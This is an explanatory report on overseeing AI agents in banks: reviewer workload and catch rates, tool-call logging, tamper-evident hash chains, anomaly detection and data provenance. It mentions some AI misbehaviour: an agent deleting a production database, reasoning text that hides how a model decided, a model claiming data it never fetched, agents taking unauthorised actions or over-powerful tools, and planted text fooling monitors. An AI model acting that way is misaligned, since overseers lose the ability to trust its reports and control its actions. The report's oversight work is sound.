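The first decision covers only saving, so someone still has to check the figure before the report reaches a committee. For the most serious writes, one approver may not be enough. The Financial Stability Board's draft suggested human approval or dual authorisation when an agent executes transactions above a certain value.

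### How much review time a bank needs

Suppose the rule sends reviewers 400 proposals a day, and each takes three minutes to review. That is 20 hours of work. If one person can review carefully for five hours a day, the bank needs four reviewers. Two reviewers would have only 90 seconds for each proposal, and one would have 45.

If a review takes three minutes and two of those go to opening and reading the source document, a reviewer with only 90 seconds has to skip the document for most proposals. They can then judge only whether the change looks plausible, and an agent's errors usually look plausible too. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), regular AI users similarly said that under time pressure they prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the AI had produced the output.

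Staff can save time by reviewing proposals in batches. If they group the 400 proposals into 40 batches of ten and spend ten minutes on each, the work takes 6 hours 40 minutes. This works well when the changes have a common cause, such as a new postcode format, because the reviewer can check the reasoning once. Batching is a poor fit for unrelated addresses, since a reviewer can easily miss one pair of swapped digits among nine correct entries.

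The other way is to tighten the rule so that people see only the riskiest proposals. If it selects 60 of the 400, review takes three hours, and the other 340 take effect after automatic checks alone. If 2% of those are wrong, about seven errors a day take effect unreviewed by a person. *Approve What, Exactly?* also simulated reviewers who grow more likely to approve with each prompt, and concluded that cutting prompts helps only if the remaining ones are the ones that matter.

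A bank can't work out how many reviewers it needs from an agent's accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 400 proposals a day, that difference would add about two hours of review daily.

Some systems attach a confidence score to each output. The Financial Stability Board's draft mentions these scores as a possible defence against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer, but they could have the opposite effect. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. It may be better to use the score to select cases for review and hide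 it from the reviewer.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Dissanayake and colleagues ran the test closest to a bank's code review. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a planted defect that passed the visible checks. The researchers had told participants that those checks covered only basic functions.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at four or five out of five. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a change is safe.

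Beginner programmers resolved 16.7% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to the share resolved. A bank should probably choose approvers who know the work well, even if they have rarely used an agent.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after the failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people.

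Several experiments outside banking have tested whether people treat a mistake differently when they think a machine made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, which was labelled as coming from an AI or a person. The study included 1,300 teachers, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. When the score was too harsh, the unfairness left after the teachers' corrections was 22% larger under the AI label.

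The evidence from finance is mixed. In an audit experiment described by the Wisconsin School of Business, financial managers considered an auditor's valuation of a patent. Among managers whose companies used AI, the amount they accepted was nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when the evidence came from an AI system. This shows greater trust in AI, but the trust was not necessarily misplaced, because the experiment did not depend on the AI being wrong. However, Moone (2026), in *Study*, notes that some experienced auditors who are unfamiliar with AI may be less inclined to accept information from it. A checker who rejects sound proposals wastes time and leads colleagues to ignore rejections.

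People can review AI output well in some settings. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for reviewing court rulings against defendants who had not responded. Reviewers caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and its correct advice helped them more than its errors hurt them. They judged each legal requirement separately, which may have helped. A bank could similarly ask the checker to confirm the source, the value and the customer separately instead of offering a single "approve" button.

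Adding an AI reviewer does not guarantee that the human reviewer will catch serious problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written code reviews found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time.

### How often people approve agents' requests

Approval rates in real use are harder to find. In the test by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw only a short description approved 73% of all requests, when they should have approved 50%.

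In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers in open-source projects over seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the second. Written comments fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over roughly the same period.

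Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this best. But they did not directly measure the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the period. If the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review was a factor in 105, including 80 where the user had switched on automatic approval and 31 where the prompt did not explain what the command would do. Because the sample includes only reported problems, it can't be used to estimate how common automatic approval is. But a bank should at least remove the "always allow" option from any tool that writes to a live record.

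Fewer prompts may reduce the temptation to approve requests without checking them. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that its coding agent asks for permission 84% less often when it runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the software approves actions automatically. This works only if the sandbox's boundaries are correct.

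### Testing the reviewers

Suppose a reviewer approves 396 of the day's 400 proposals, or 99%. If four proposals were wrong and the reviewer rejected them, both the agent and the reviewer did well. If 20 were wrong and the reviewer caught only four, the approval rate is still 99%, but 16 errors have taken effect.

The bank can tell these cases apart by planting errors. It might mix 50 artificial errors into a month's proposals and set the software to keep them out of the live record even if the reviewer approves them. If the reviewer catches 10 of the 50, their catch rate is 20%, so rejecting four genuine errors a day implies that there are about 20 a day in total (4 ÷ 0.2). If they catch 48, the same four rejections imply a total of about four.

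This estimate assumes that the rejections were correct and that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. It is also imprecise when few errors are planted. A reviewer who catches eight out of ten could have a true catch rate between about 44% and 97%.

Telling reviewers what they missed may improve their work. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their own results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects that participants resolved rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could account for some of that increase.

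Time per item is useful but easy to misread. In the same study, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. A bank should also measure how long a proposal is open on the reviewer's screen rather than how long it waits for a response. In Yu and colleagues' data, reviewers' median response time rose over time from 3.9 hours to 13.5, while they wrote fewer comments.

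A second reviewer can repeat a random sample of decisions without seeing the first reviewer's answers. If there are 400 proposals a day, repeating 5% of them takes an hour. The second review will miss errors that both people tend to overlook, which is another reason to plant known errors among the proposals.

The Financial Stability Board's draft and JPMorgan Chase's response both recommend looking for reviewers who approve everything and for repeated overrides, which may mean that the agent is doing the wrong job. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and sending long runs of approvals for a second review. A reviewer whose manager counts only cleared cases has a reason to approve. The Board's draft suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions.

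### Whether approval or automatic limits should come first

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for human oversight while an agent runs, because an agent's mistakes can be costly or irreversible and reviewing the finished output doesn't reliably catch them. JPMorgan Chase also calls human involvement an important safeguard, particularly for irreversible or high-impact actions. A person may notice that a payment makes no sense even when it is within fixed limits, which block only what their author foresaw.

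The argument against human approval is that people can't keep up. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each action impossible when an agent plans and acts across a long task. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* notes that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and could go wrong at any of them. In the experiments, reviewers missed many errors even when they had only a few cases to consider.

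Automatic checks can do better on violations that software can define. Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor behind their approval screen as a gate with no human reviewer. It cut the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. But it detected only 89.2% of violations, and someone has to state a restriction before the monitor can check for it.

Neither side wants people to approve every step, or software alone to release a large irreversible payment. JPMorgan Chase accepts that human review has practical limits and recommends preventive controls alongside it. Because reviewers miss many errors, a bank should first set automatic limits tight enough that one careless approval can't cause a loss the bank couldn't absorb. Human approval then covers the serious actions those limits still allow.

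People can also approve the rules an agent proposes instead of each decision that follows from them. The Asian Banker describes a large bank whose fraud systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day. An agent proposes new detection rules, and analysts approve every rule before it goes live. The bank has used the system to write or update 75% of its rules for detecting card fraud. Fraud losses have fallen by more than a fifth, partly because of the system. The account does not give how many proposals the analysts rejected.

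## Logging tool calls and using the logs

Policy checks and reviewers let some errors through. To investigate them, a bank needs a log with one record for each tool call.

### What a tool-call record contains

Suppose a company applies for an account a month after moving, and the company register still shows its old address. The onboarding agent makes a tool call to stage the new address for application 1057. The policy service escalates the call because the address differs from the register, and an officer approves it. The software could then write this record:

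| Field | Example | What the bank can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Task | T-8841 | Which calls belong together |
| Record and parent | 8, caused by 7 | Which step led to the call |
| Agent | Onboarding agent, account 03 | Which agent acted |
| User | Officer 212, who assigned the task | Whose authority the agent used |
| Versions | Model build 2 October; prompt 14; tool 3.1 | Whether a recent change could explain an error |
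| Call requested | stage_detail: application 1057, address, "9 Dock Street, Leeds" | What the model asked for |
| Policy result | Escalated under line 3 of policy version 12 | Which rule applied |
| Approval | Officer 318, 10:42:07, used once | Who approved it, and whether they also launched the task |
| Call executed | Same arguments as requested | Whether the approved action is the one that ran |
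| Result | "Saved", with a fingerprint of the full response | What came back |
| State change | Address in staging record: blank to "9 Dock Street, Leeds" | What to reverse if the change was wrong |
| Times | Requested 10:39:51, executed 10:42:08 | The order of events |
| Error | None | Whether the call failed |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a design that includes most of these fields. The design keeps the requested call separate from the executed one because the two can differ. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists a mismatch between the approved and the executed action among the problems that an audit of agents must address.

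The fingerprint is a hash, a short string that software calculates from data. Any change to the data gives a different hash. If the agent reads a 40-page PDF, the log can hold the hash instead of the document. The bank can later confirm which version the agent read, provided it still has the PDF.

The approval field includes a count because an agent that retries a step or restarts after a crash may use one approval several times, as Shah and Kathrotia point out. They also cite a study that ran existing agent logs through an automatic monitor. Because the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, the monitor wrongly flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

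Each record names its parent, so software can arrange the records into a trace:

```
Task T-8841: application 1057, assigned by officer 212
  1  model call
     2  open_document    application form          allowed
  3  model call
     4  lookup_company   address: 2 Canal Row      allowed
  5  model call
     6  stage_detail     application 1075          refused
  7  model call
     8  stage_detail     address: 9 Dock Street    escalated, approved
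```

Record 6 is worth keeping even though the refused call had no effect, because a series of refused calls may be the first sign of a faulty prompt or an attack. If the agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent's records include the sub-agent's own identity and the step that started it.

### What OpenTelemetry covers

Many monitoring products use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is a span, which describes one operation and links to the operation that caused it. The project has added conventions for generative AI that standardize field names so that different products can read each other's spans.

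OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires a tool-call span to include the type of operation and, if the call failed, the type of error. The span should include the tool's name and, where available, an identifier for the call. Arguments and results are optional, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's name, identifier and version.

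With these defaults, a bank would know that the onboarding agent called the staging tool at 10:42 without an error, but not which application or address the call concerned. For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content of calls elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span.

The tool-call fields do not include the policy result, the approval or the person behind the request. Shah and Kathrotia add that the conventions have no labels for how trustworthy or sensitive a piece of data is. A bank can define its own fields for all of these, but would then have to make sure each of its monitoring products can use them.

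The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) says that OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and that they had no official release there as of 21 August. An earlier release replaced the field for the AI system with a differently named field for the model's provider, according to Greptime (2026), a database vendor. An investigator who searched a year of traces for the old name would miss every record after the change, so each record should include the version of the conventions it follows.

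### Where to record the calls

A bank can record a tool call at the gateway (the software that every call should pass through), at the server that runs the tool, or in the system that the tool changes.

The gateway is the best place to start logging because it has the task, the user, the policy result and any approval, and because refused calls never reach the tool server or the customer database. For calls it allows, though, the gateway can record only the outcome the tool reports. The tool server can record the exact database command it ran, and the customer database can record the old and new values. If the gateway passes the task number along with each call, staff can match all three records.

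The target system's log also records actions that bypassed the gateway. At PocketOS, a gateway that covered only the coding agent's approved tools could have missed the request that deleted the production database, but the cloud provider's log would have contained it. A bank can check for these actions daily by listing all changes made under its agents' accounts and looking for any without a matching gateway record. It also has to look for agents' activity under other accounts, because an agent that uses a person's password will appear in the database log under that person's name.

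An agent's own summary can't replace these records, because it may be wrong, and a hidden instruction could make the model leave out a call. Text that looks like part of the log can also be false. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which one planted line made a simple check of data origins miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The fix was to have the software match each tool result to the call that produced it and ignore any claim in the result about its origin.

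### Whether to store the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before making a tool call. Experts disagree about whether to store it. In its draft, the Financial Stability Board asked banks to document an agent's reasoning at each autonomous decision, but Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave such reasoning out of their records.

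Stored reasoning can help staff find the cause of an error. If the onboarding agent stages the wrong director, its reasoning may show that it misread "former director", which would be hard to guess from the tool calls. There is also some evidence that models' explanations are informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that other models predicted a model's answers to altered versions of a question more accurately when they were given its explanation than when they were not.

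Bindschaedler and colleagues object that reasoning text varies between models and versions and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that the supplier's contract may forbid customers to log it. Developers may also withhold the raw text, partly because competitors could train their own models on it.

More fundamentally, the text may not reflect how the model reached its decision. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a November review, describes three ways this can happen. A model may settle on an answer and then produce a plausible justification. It may need to generate the text to compute the answer, even though the words do not describe the computation. Or its choice of words may encode information that a reader would not notice.

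Current models still have this problem. According to the review, Anthropic's latest system cards, which report its tests of new models, consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in more powerful models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra suggests that in some scenarios its reasoning is less faithful than a previous-generation model's. No leading developer publishes a full set of tests covering all three failures.

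*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models used a hint in the prompt to answer a question and never mentioned it. Some models also kept producing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reports that some changes to the details of a scenario substantially altered models' decisions but did not appear in their explanations.

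A model's good track record also does not show that its stated reasoning is reliable. *RFEval* (2026) found no reliable link between how often a model was right and whether its stated reasoning determined its answers. Reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task, according to research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. Stated reasoning may therefore be least reliable for a bank's most routine work, such as copying an address from a form, because that work takes little reasoning.

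A reasonable compromise is to store the agent's reasoning for higher-risk tasks, where the contract allows it, separately and with a shorter retention period. Investigators can use the reasoning to form a theory, then test it against the tool calls. If the reasoning leads them to suspect that a particular document caused a mistake, they can rerun the task without it and see whether the agent still makes the mistake.

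### Making changes to the log detectable

Someone who wants to hide a mistake may try to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by calculating each record's hash from the record and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

Here r_i is record i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins the two pieces of data.

A toy version shows how this works. Suppose each record contains one number, and the hash function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the record's number and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from zero. The report agent's overdue-loan task, in millions of dollars, would give:

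| Record | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. October balance | 412 | 0 × 7 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| 2. September balance | 398 | 412 × 7 + 398 = 3,282 | 282 |
| 3. Change written to the draft | 14 | 282 × 7 + 14 = 1,988 | 988 |

If somebody later changes the 412 in record 1 to 372, the record no longer matches its hash. If they also change that hash to 372, record 2's hash should be 002 (372 × 7 + 398 = 3,002), but the log still has 282. To hide the edit, they have to recalculate every later hash, which changes the final hash from 988 to 028.

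It would be easy to find another record that gives the same three digits, but SHA-256 produces a string long enough that nobody knows a practical way to find a second record that matches it.

Anyone with full control of the log can rewrite the whole chain so that it passes every check. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' calls, notes that only a comparison with an outside copy would reveal the change. If the bank had saved the original hash, 988, somewhere the log's administrators could not reach, it could compare it with the new hash, 028, and detect the edit. The bank needs to copy only the latest hash, not the whole log.

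Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these limits by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A chain in which each record stored the previous record's hash detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion at the last event because no later record stored that event's hash. It also missed every fork, in which somebody shows different people different versions of the log, each internally consistent. Hashing the events in batches made changes to the last event detectable, and publishing the batch hashes on a public blockchain did the same for forks.

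Publishing cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events at the fees they assumed. They consider it worthwhile mainly for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral record-keeper. For internal audit, they think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough. A bank could send the latest hash every five minutes to storage that internal audit controls, although somebody could still rewrite the records made since the last hash was sent.

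A hash chain cannot detect an event that the software never logged, or show that a record was true when the software wrote it. An attacker who controls the gateway can add false records that fit the chain. The daily comparison with the target systems' logs is the better defence against missing and false records.

### How two logging systems performed

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gateway that checks and logs tool calls in 14 agent frameworks. The gateway searches each call's arguments for 22 attack patterns, such as known tricks for altering a database query, and then applies the company's own policies. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and adds the decision to a signed hash chain. *Auditable Agents* (2026) notes that AEGIS logs blocked and pending calls as well as allowed and approved ones, each as a separate state.

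AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries that contained an "or" condition. AEGIS added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each call, which is negligible next to the second or more that a model typically takes to respond.

At a 1.2% false-alarm rate, a bank whose agents made 50,000 calls a day would get 600 false alarms a day, though it could adjust the rule for its database tools. The attacks came from documented techniques, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may miss new ones. A well-formed request for the wrong customer's record would probably match no attack pattern, so the bank would need a policy rule to stop it.

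Shah and Kathrotia argue in their November 2026 paper that a log of tool calls is too narrow for long tasks because many faults happen between calls. The software may drop a user's restriction when it condenses the conversation, save an untrusted claim to the agent's memory, or pass a sub-agent too much authority. Their system logs every time information moves in one of eight ways, including these three.

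They tested it on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a planted fault:

| What the log contained | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faulty step correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| All eight kinds of transfer, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| The same, with checks by a model as well | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

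Information about the source of each piece of content was the most valuable part. Without it, the system identified the faulty step in only 48.3% of cases. The fixed checks took a median of less than 0.1 milliseconds per transfer, and records averaged 524 bytes. At that size, 50,000 records a day would take up about 26 megabytes, plus any documents the bank stored with them.

These results probably overstate the benefit for a bank, because the planted faults were of six types the new records were designed to expose, and the system has not yet been tested broadly on live agents. The onboarding agent, which handles one application in a few steps and then stops, may need little more than tool-call records. The case for also recording condensed conversations and saved memories is stronger for the coding agent, which may work on one fault for hours.

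### Full logs and privacy

A log detailed enough for an investigation may contain passport numbers, salaries and confidential deals. Anyone who can read the log can see the data the agents retrieved, so if the bank doesn't restrict access to it, an engineer who is barred from the payroll system could still read payroll data there.

The bank can limit the exposure of sensitive data in its logs by splitting each record in two. The first part holds the task, tool, time, policy result and hashes, which are enough for most monitoring. The second part holds the arguments, documents and results in encrypted form. Engineers see the first part, and investigators can open the second only for a named case. The system should log who opened what, and information barriers should apply to the records as they do to the original data.

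Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand gets three keys and can't read the rest.

Passwords and access tokens should never enter the log. The software can record a token's identifier instead, which still lets staff find every call that used the token. Secrets can also appear in unexpected places, such as a file the coding agent opens, so the gateway should scan arguments and results for them before saving.

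A hash can reveal personal data. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so anyone could hash them all in moments and see which one matches the logged hash. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can reproduce without the secret key.

Removing a record from a hash chain breaks the chain, so *aiAuthZ* chains hashes of the sensitive content and keeps the content itself outside the chain. When the retention period ends, the system erases the content and adds a record of the erasure. The bank can still verify the chain and show that an agent made a decision on a given date, but nobody can recover the customer's details.

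Destroying an encryption key has the same effect as erasing the content, provided no copy of the key survives. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, software calculates each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so it can recalculate a deleted event key as long as the batch key exists. A bank using this method would do well to put records due for deletion at the same time in the same batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the General Data Protection Regulation. Compliance may depend on what the remaining fields reveal.

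### Withdrawing permissions an agent does not use

Agents tend to collect permissions as staff add them for special cases and forget to remove them. To find the surplus, the bank can compare the permissions it has granted with the calls in the log. Suppose the report agent's record for the past 13 months is as follows:

| Permission | Calls | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Query monthly totals | 4,310 | Keep |
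| Read last month's report | 13 | Keep |
| Query year-end adjustments | 6, all in January | Grant each January only |
| Query totals by branch | 0 | Withdraw |
| Query individual loans | 41, all in one week | Investigate, then withdraw |

The review period should cover at least a full year. A November review of the last 90 days would have shown no calls for year-end adjustments, and the agent would have failed in January.

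The last row shows why a bank shouldn't keep a permission just because the agent uses it. Yang and colleagues found in tests that some models choose powerful tools when weaker ones would be enough. For each permission in use, the reviewer should read a few traces and check whether the task needed that permission.

The bank can use the same comparison to narrow the arguments a tool accepts. If the agent is allowed to query any date but has only queried month-ends, the bank can limit the tool to month-ends. Staff need a quick way to restore a permission that turns out to be needed, or they will resist giving any up.

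### Detecting unusual access

Software can also search the log for calls that do not fit an agent's normal pattern, such as a query at an odd hour or an unusual number of customers in one task. The difficulty is that improper calls are rare. Suppose a bank's agents make 50,000 calls a day, of which 5 are improper. A detector catches 90% of improper calls and wrongly flags 0.5% of proper ones:

- True alerts: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 a day
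- False alerts: 49,995 × 0.005 ≈ 250 a day

Only about one alert in 57 is real, even though the detector's error rates look low. If each alert takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes 21 hours of staff time a day. With so many false alarms, staff may start to close alerts without reading them. The detector also misses one improper call every two days on average.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few improper calls. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.05% of proper calls, it would produce 25 false alerts a day, and about one alert in seven would be real. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% at the original false-alarm rate would add only about one real alert every two days.

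The bank could reduce false alerts by requiring a second, independent sign before alerting anyone. If that test kept 80% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones, staff would see 3.6 true alerts and 25 false ones a day, but they would miss nearly one more tool call a day that warranted an alert. The bank could also combine alerts from the same task, since one faulty task may produce dozens, and compare each agent with its own history rather than with other agents. The report agent does much the same work every month, so its pattern should be easier to learn than a person's.

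Fixed rules can catch some improper access without statistical detection. If the policy-check agent requests a transaction outside its current batch, the gateway can refuse the call and raise an alert. Statistical detection is better reserved for access that the rules allow but that has no apparent connection to the agent's task.

### Tracing a wrong figure to its cause

Consider the report agent's incomplete total of $372 million for overdue loans, which made a rise from September's $398 million look like a fall. In December, a manager notices that the finance department has $412 million for the same date. An investigator starts from the sentence in the report and works backwards:

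1. The record of the write to the draft shows that the $372 million came from record 5, a database query.
2. The arguments of record 5 list four loan categories. September's query listed five, including credit cards.
3. Record 3 is an earlier query with all five categories. It failed with a timeout error.
4. The model then tried again with fewer categories. The second query worked, and the draft did not mention the omission.
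5. The investigator runs the original query against the October data and gets $412 million.

The agent had permission for every call, and record 5 on its own looks like a normal query. A reviewer can see the cause only by reading it together with the failed call in record 3, which a log of only successful calls would have left out. Step 5 also requires the bank to have kept October's data unchanged, or at least to know which version the agent used.

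The investigator can then search other traces for a failed query followed by a narrower one, to find reports with the same fault that nobody has questioned yet. The bank could fix the tool so that it returns either all five categories or none.

### Auditing the whole path

An auditor who samples individual tool calls would probably pass every step of that task. Auditors should therefore sample whole tasks, including some that failed or that staff stopped. They should also include tasks with correct results, because Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which agents often delivered correct work but took an unauthorised action along the way. They also cite a study of security fixes that passed their tests but were still vulnerable, in which the mistake rarely began in the step that edited the code.

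Surapani and colleagues say an auditor should trace authority and information separately through a task. Authority passes from the user to the agent, any sub-agents and then the tool. Information may come from the user, a document or another tool's result. For application 1057, the auditor would check that officer 212 was allowed to handle it and that no later step had more authority than the officer passed on. They would then check that the new address came from the applicant's form, that officer 318 approved the same value that reached the staging record, and that the agent's access ended with the task.

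Some paths run through more than one task. In the earlier example of a leaked passport, the onboarding agent and the coding agent handled the file in separate tasks. Both traces contain the file's hash, so the auditor can search for hashes that appear in the traces of two agents and follow the file from one to the other. If an agent changes the file even slightly, the hash no longer matches, and the auditor needs a record of which file the new one came from.

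The auditor should check a sample of changes in the customer database against the traces to test whether the log is complete, and check a sample of traces against the database to test whether the log is accurate. The auditor can also ask for a test task that uses artificial data and has a forbidden path planted in it, then see whether the bank's staff can find the path from the log alone.

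## Documenting where the agent's data came from

The tool-call log shows that the report agent queried the risk database for October's overdue loans, but not whether that database was the right source or whether its copy of the loan data was up to date. To check both, a bank needs a register of approved sources, which staff write in advance, and a provenance record, which software writes each time an agent uses a source.

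### The source register and the provenance record

The register sets out what agents may use and for what purpose. An entry for the risk database might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | Risk database, monthly loan table |
| Owner | Head of credit risk data |
| Origin | Nightly copy of the loan ledger |
| Freshness | Month-end figures usable from the third working day |
| Fit for | Monthly balances and arrears by loan category |
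| Not fit for | A customer's balance today |
| Definitions | "Days overdue" runs from the oldest unpaid instalment |
| Compare with | Finance department's total, within 0.1% |
| Next review | March 2027 |

OSFI suggests restricting AI systems to trusted and approved data sources, but approval means little unless it specifies what the source is for. The official company register, for example, is a good source for a company's directors but a poor one for where it actually trades, so the "fit for" field matters more than the source's name. Listing a source as approved doesn't give every agent access to it, since each agent has its own read permissions.

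The provenance record describes one use of a source. For the report agent's October figure, it might contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Register entry | Risk database, monthly loan table, version 7 of the entry |
| Tool call | Call 3 in the report task |
| Query | Full text |
| Date of the data | 31 October 2026 |
| Copy loaded | 4 November 2026, 02:10 |
| Values returned | $331.87 million and €68.24 million, with a hash of the full result |
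| Transformations | Euros converted at 1.174; total rounded to the nearest million |
| Labels | Internal system; confidential |
| Used in | October risk report, line 14 |

For a document, the record would have the file's hash and the page number instead of the query. Shah and Kathrotia recommend that the software attach the source and trust labels when a tool returns its result, before the model handles the content. This also helps expose invented data. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a test of agents' reliability, cites a bug report about a model that claimed to have data without calling the tool. If only the software can create provenance records, a figure the model made up will not have one.

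### BCBS 239 and data lineage

Large banks already have to document their risk data. During the financial crisis that began in 2007, many could not add up their exposures quickly and accurately across the whole group. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, responded in 2013 with *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, known as BCBS 239. Eleven of the 14 principles are for banks and three for supervisors.

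The principles apply to global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the world's financial system. The first such banks had until January 2016 to comply, and banks designated later get three years. The committee strongly suggests that national supervisors also apply the principles to banks that are important to their own economies. Supervisors can extend them to smaller banks too, but some countries have not required even the largest banks to follow them.

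Three of the demands matter most for the report agent. A bank should compare its risk data with the original sources, including accounting data, and explain any differences. It should identify and explain material gaps in the data. It should also keep an inventory of the checks it applies to the numbers in its reports. The draft report that omitted a loan category and gave a total of $372 million would have failed the second demand because it did not mention the omission.

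Banks also need data lineage, the ability to trace data from its origin to its final use. The overdue balance might start in the payment system, pass through the loan ledger and the risk database, and end in the report. If the figure is wrong, staff can use lineage to find which systems to check and which other reports use the same data.

The latest graded assessment of compliance, the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023), covered 31 of the largest banks and used data from June 2022. Only two banks complied fully with every principle, and no principle was fully adopted by all 31, although most banks were at least largely compliant. The average rating for the accuracy of risk reports had fallen since 2019, and several banks lacked complete data lineage.

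The Basel Committee returned to its risk data principles in January 2026 with a newsletter, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026). It did not publish new ratings, as Kutler notes in *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* (2026). The newsletter attributes the difficulty of tracing data lineage to old systems and scattered data, and says the use of AI in this work is still at an early stage. In the euro area, the ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025) reported slow progress and no improvement in banks' average score for risk data over the previous year.

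These gaps also affect agents. An agent's provenance record may point to the right table, but that doesn't help much if nobody has mapped where the table's contents come from.

It also makes lineage harder to document. A conventional report runs the same code every month, so staff can map its lineage once and update the map when the code changes. The report agent may write a different query each month, so the bank has to record the lineage of each report separately. BCBS 239 favours automation because it reduces errors, and calls for extra controls where a bank relies on manual work such as spreadsheets. An agent is automated, but its method can vary as an analyst's can, so a bank would be wise to apply the extra controls to it too. One such control is to let the agent choose from a set of approved queries and fill in only the date. The principles also cover outsourced processes, so they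 still apply if the agent runs on a supplier's model.

### One figure from query to printed number

The October report said that overdue retail loans were "$412 million, up $14 million (3.5%)". With invented figures, the agent's query might be:

```
SELECT currency, SUM(balance)
FROM   loans_monthly
WHERE  reporting_date = '2026-10-31'
AND    days_overdue > 90
AND    category IN ('mortgage', 'card', 'car', 'personal', 'overdraft')
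GROUP  BY currency
```

The three conditions after "WHERE" are filters. They select loans by date, by how late the payments are and by category. The query then adds up the balances in each currency, and the rest of the calculation runs as follows:

1. The database uses the copy of the ledger that it loaded at 02:10 on 4 November. This was the third working day of the month, so the copy meets the freshness rule.
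2. It returns $331.87 million and €68.24 million.
3. At the month-end rate of $1.174 to the euro, the euro loans are worth $80.11 million.
4. The total is $411.98 million, which rounds to $412 million.
5. The same steps for September give $398.04 million. The difference is $13.94 million, or 3.5%.
6. The agent writes the sentence, and the software links it to the provenance records for both months.

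Software should do steps 3 to 5, because it can record the formula and repeat it exactly. The bank also needs a rule on when to round. If the totals had been $412.4 million and $397.6 million, rounding to the nearest million before subtracting would give a rise of $14 million, while rounding afterward would give $15 million.

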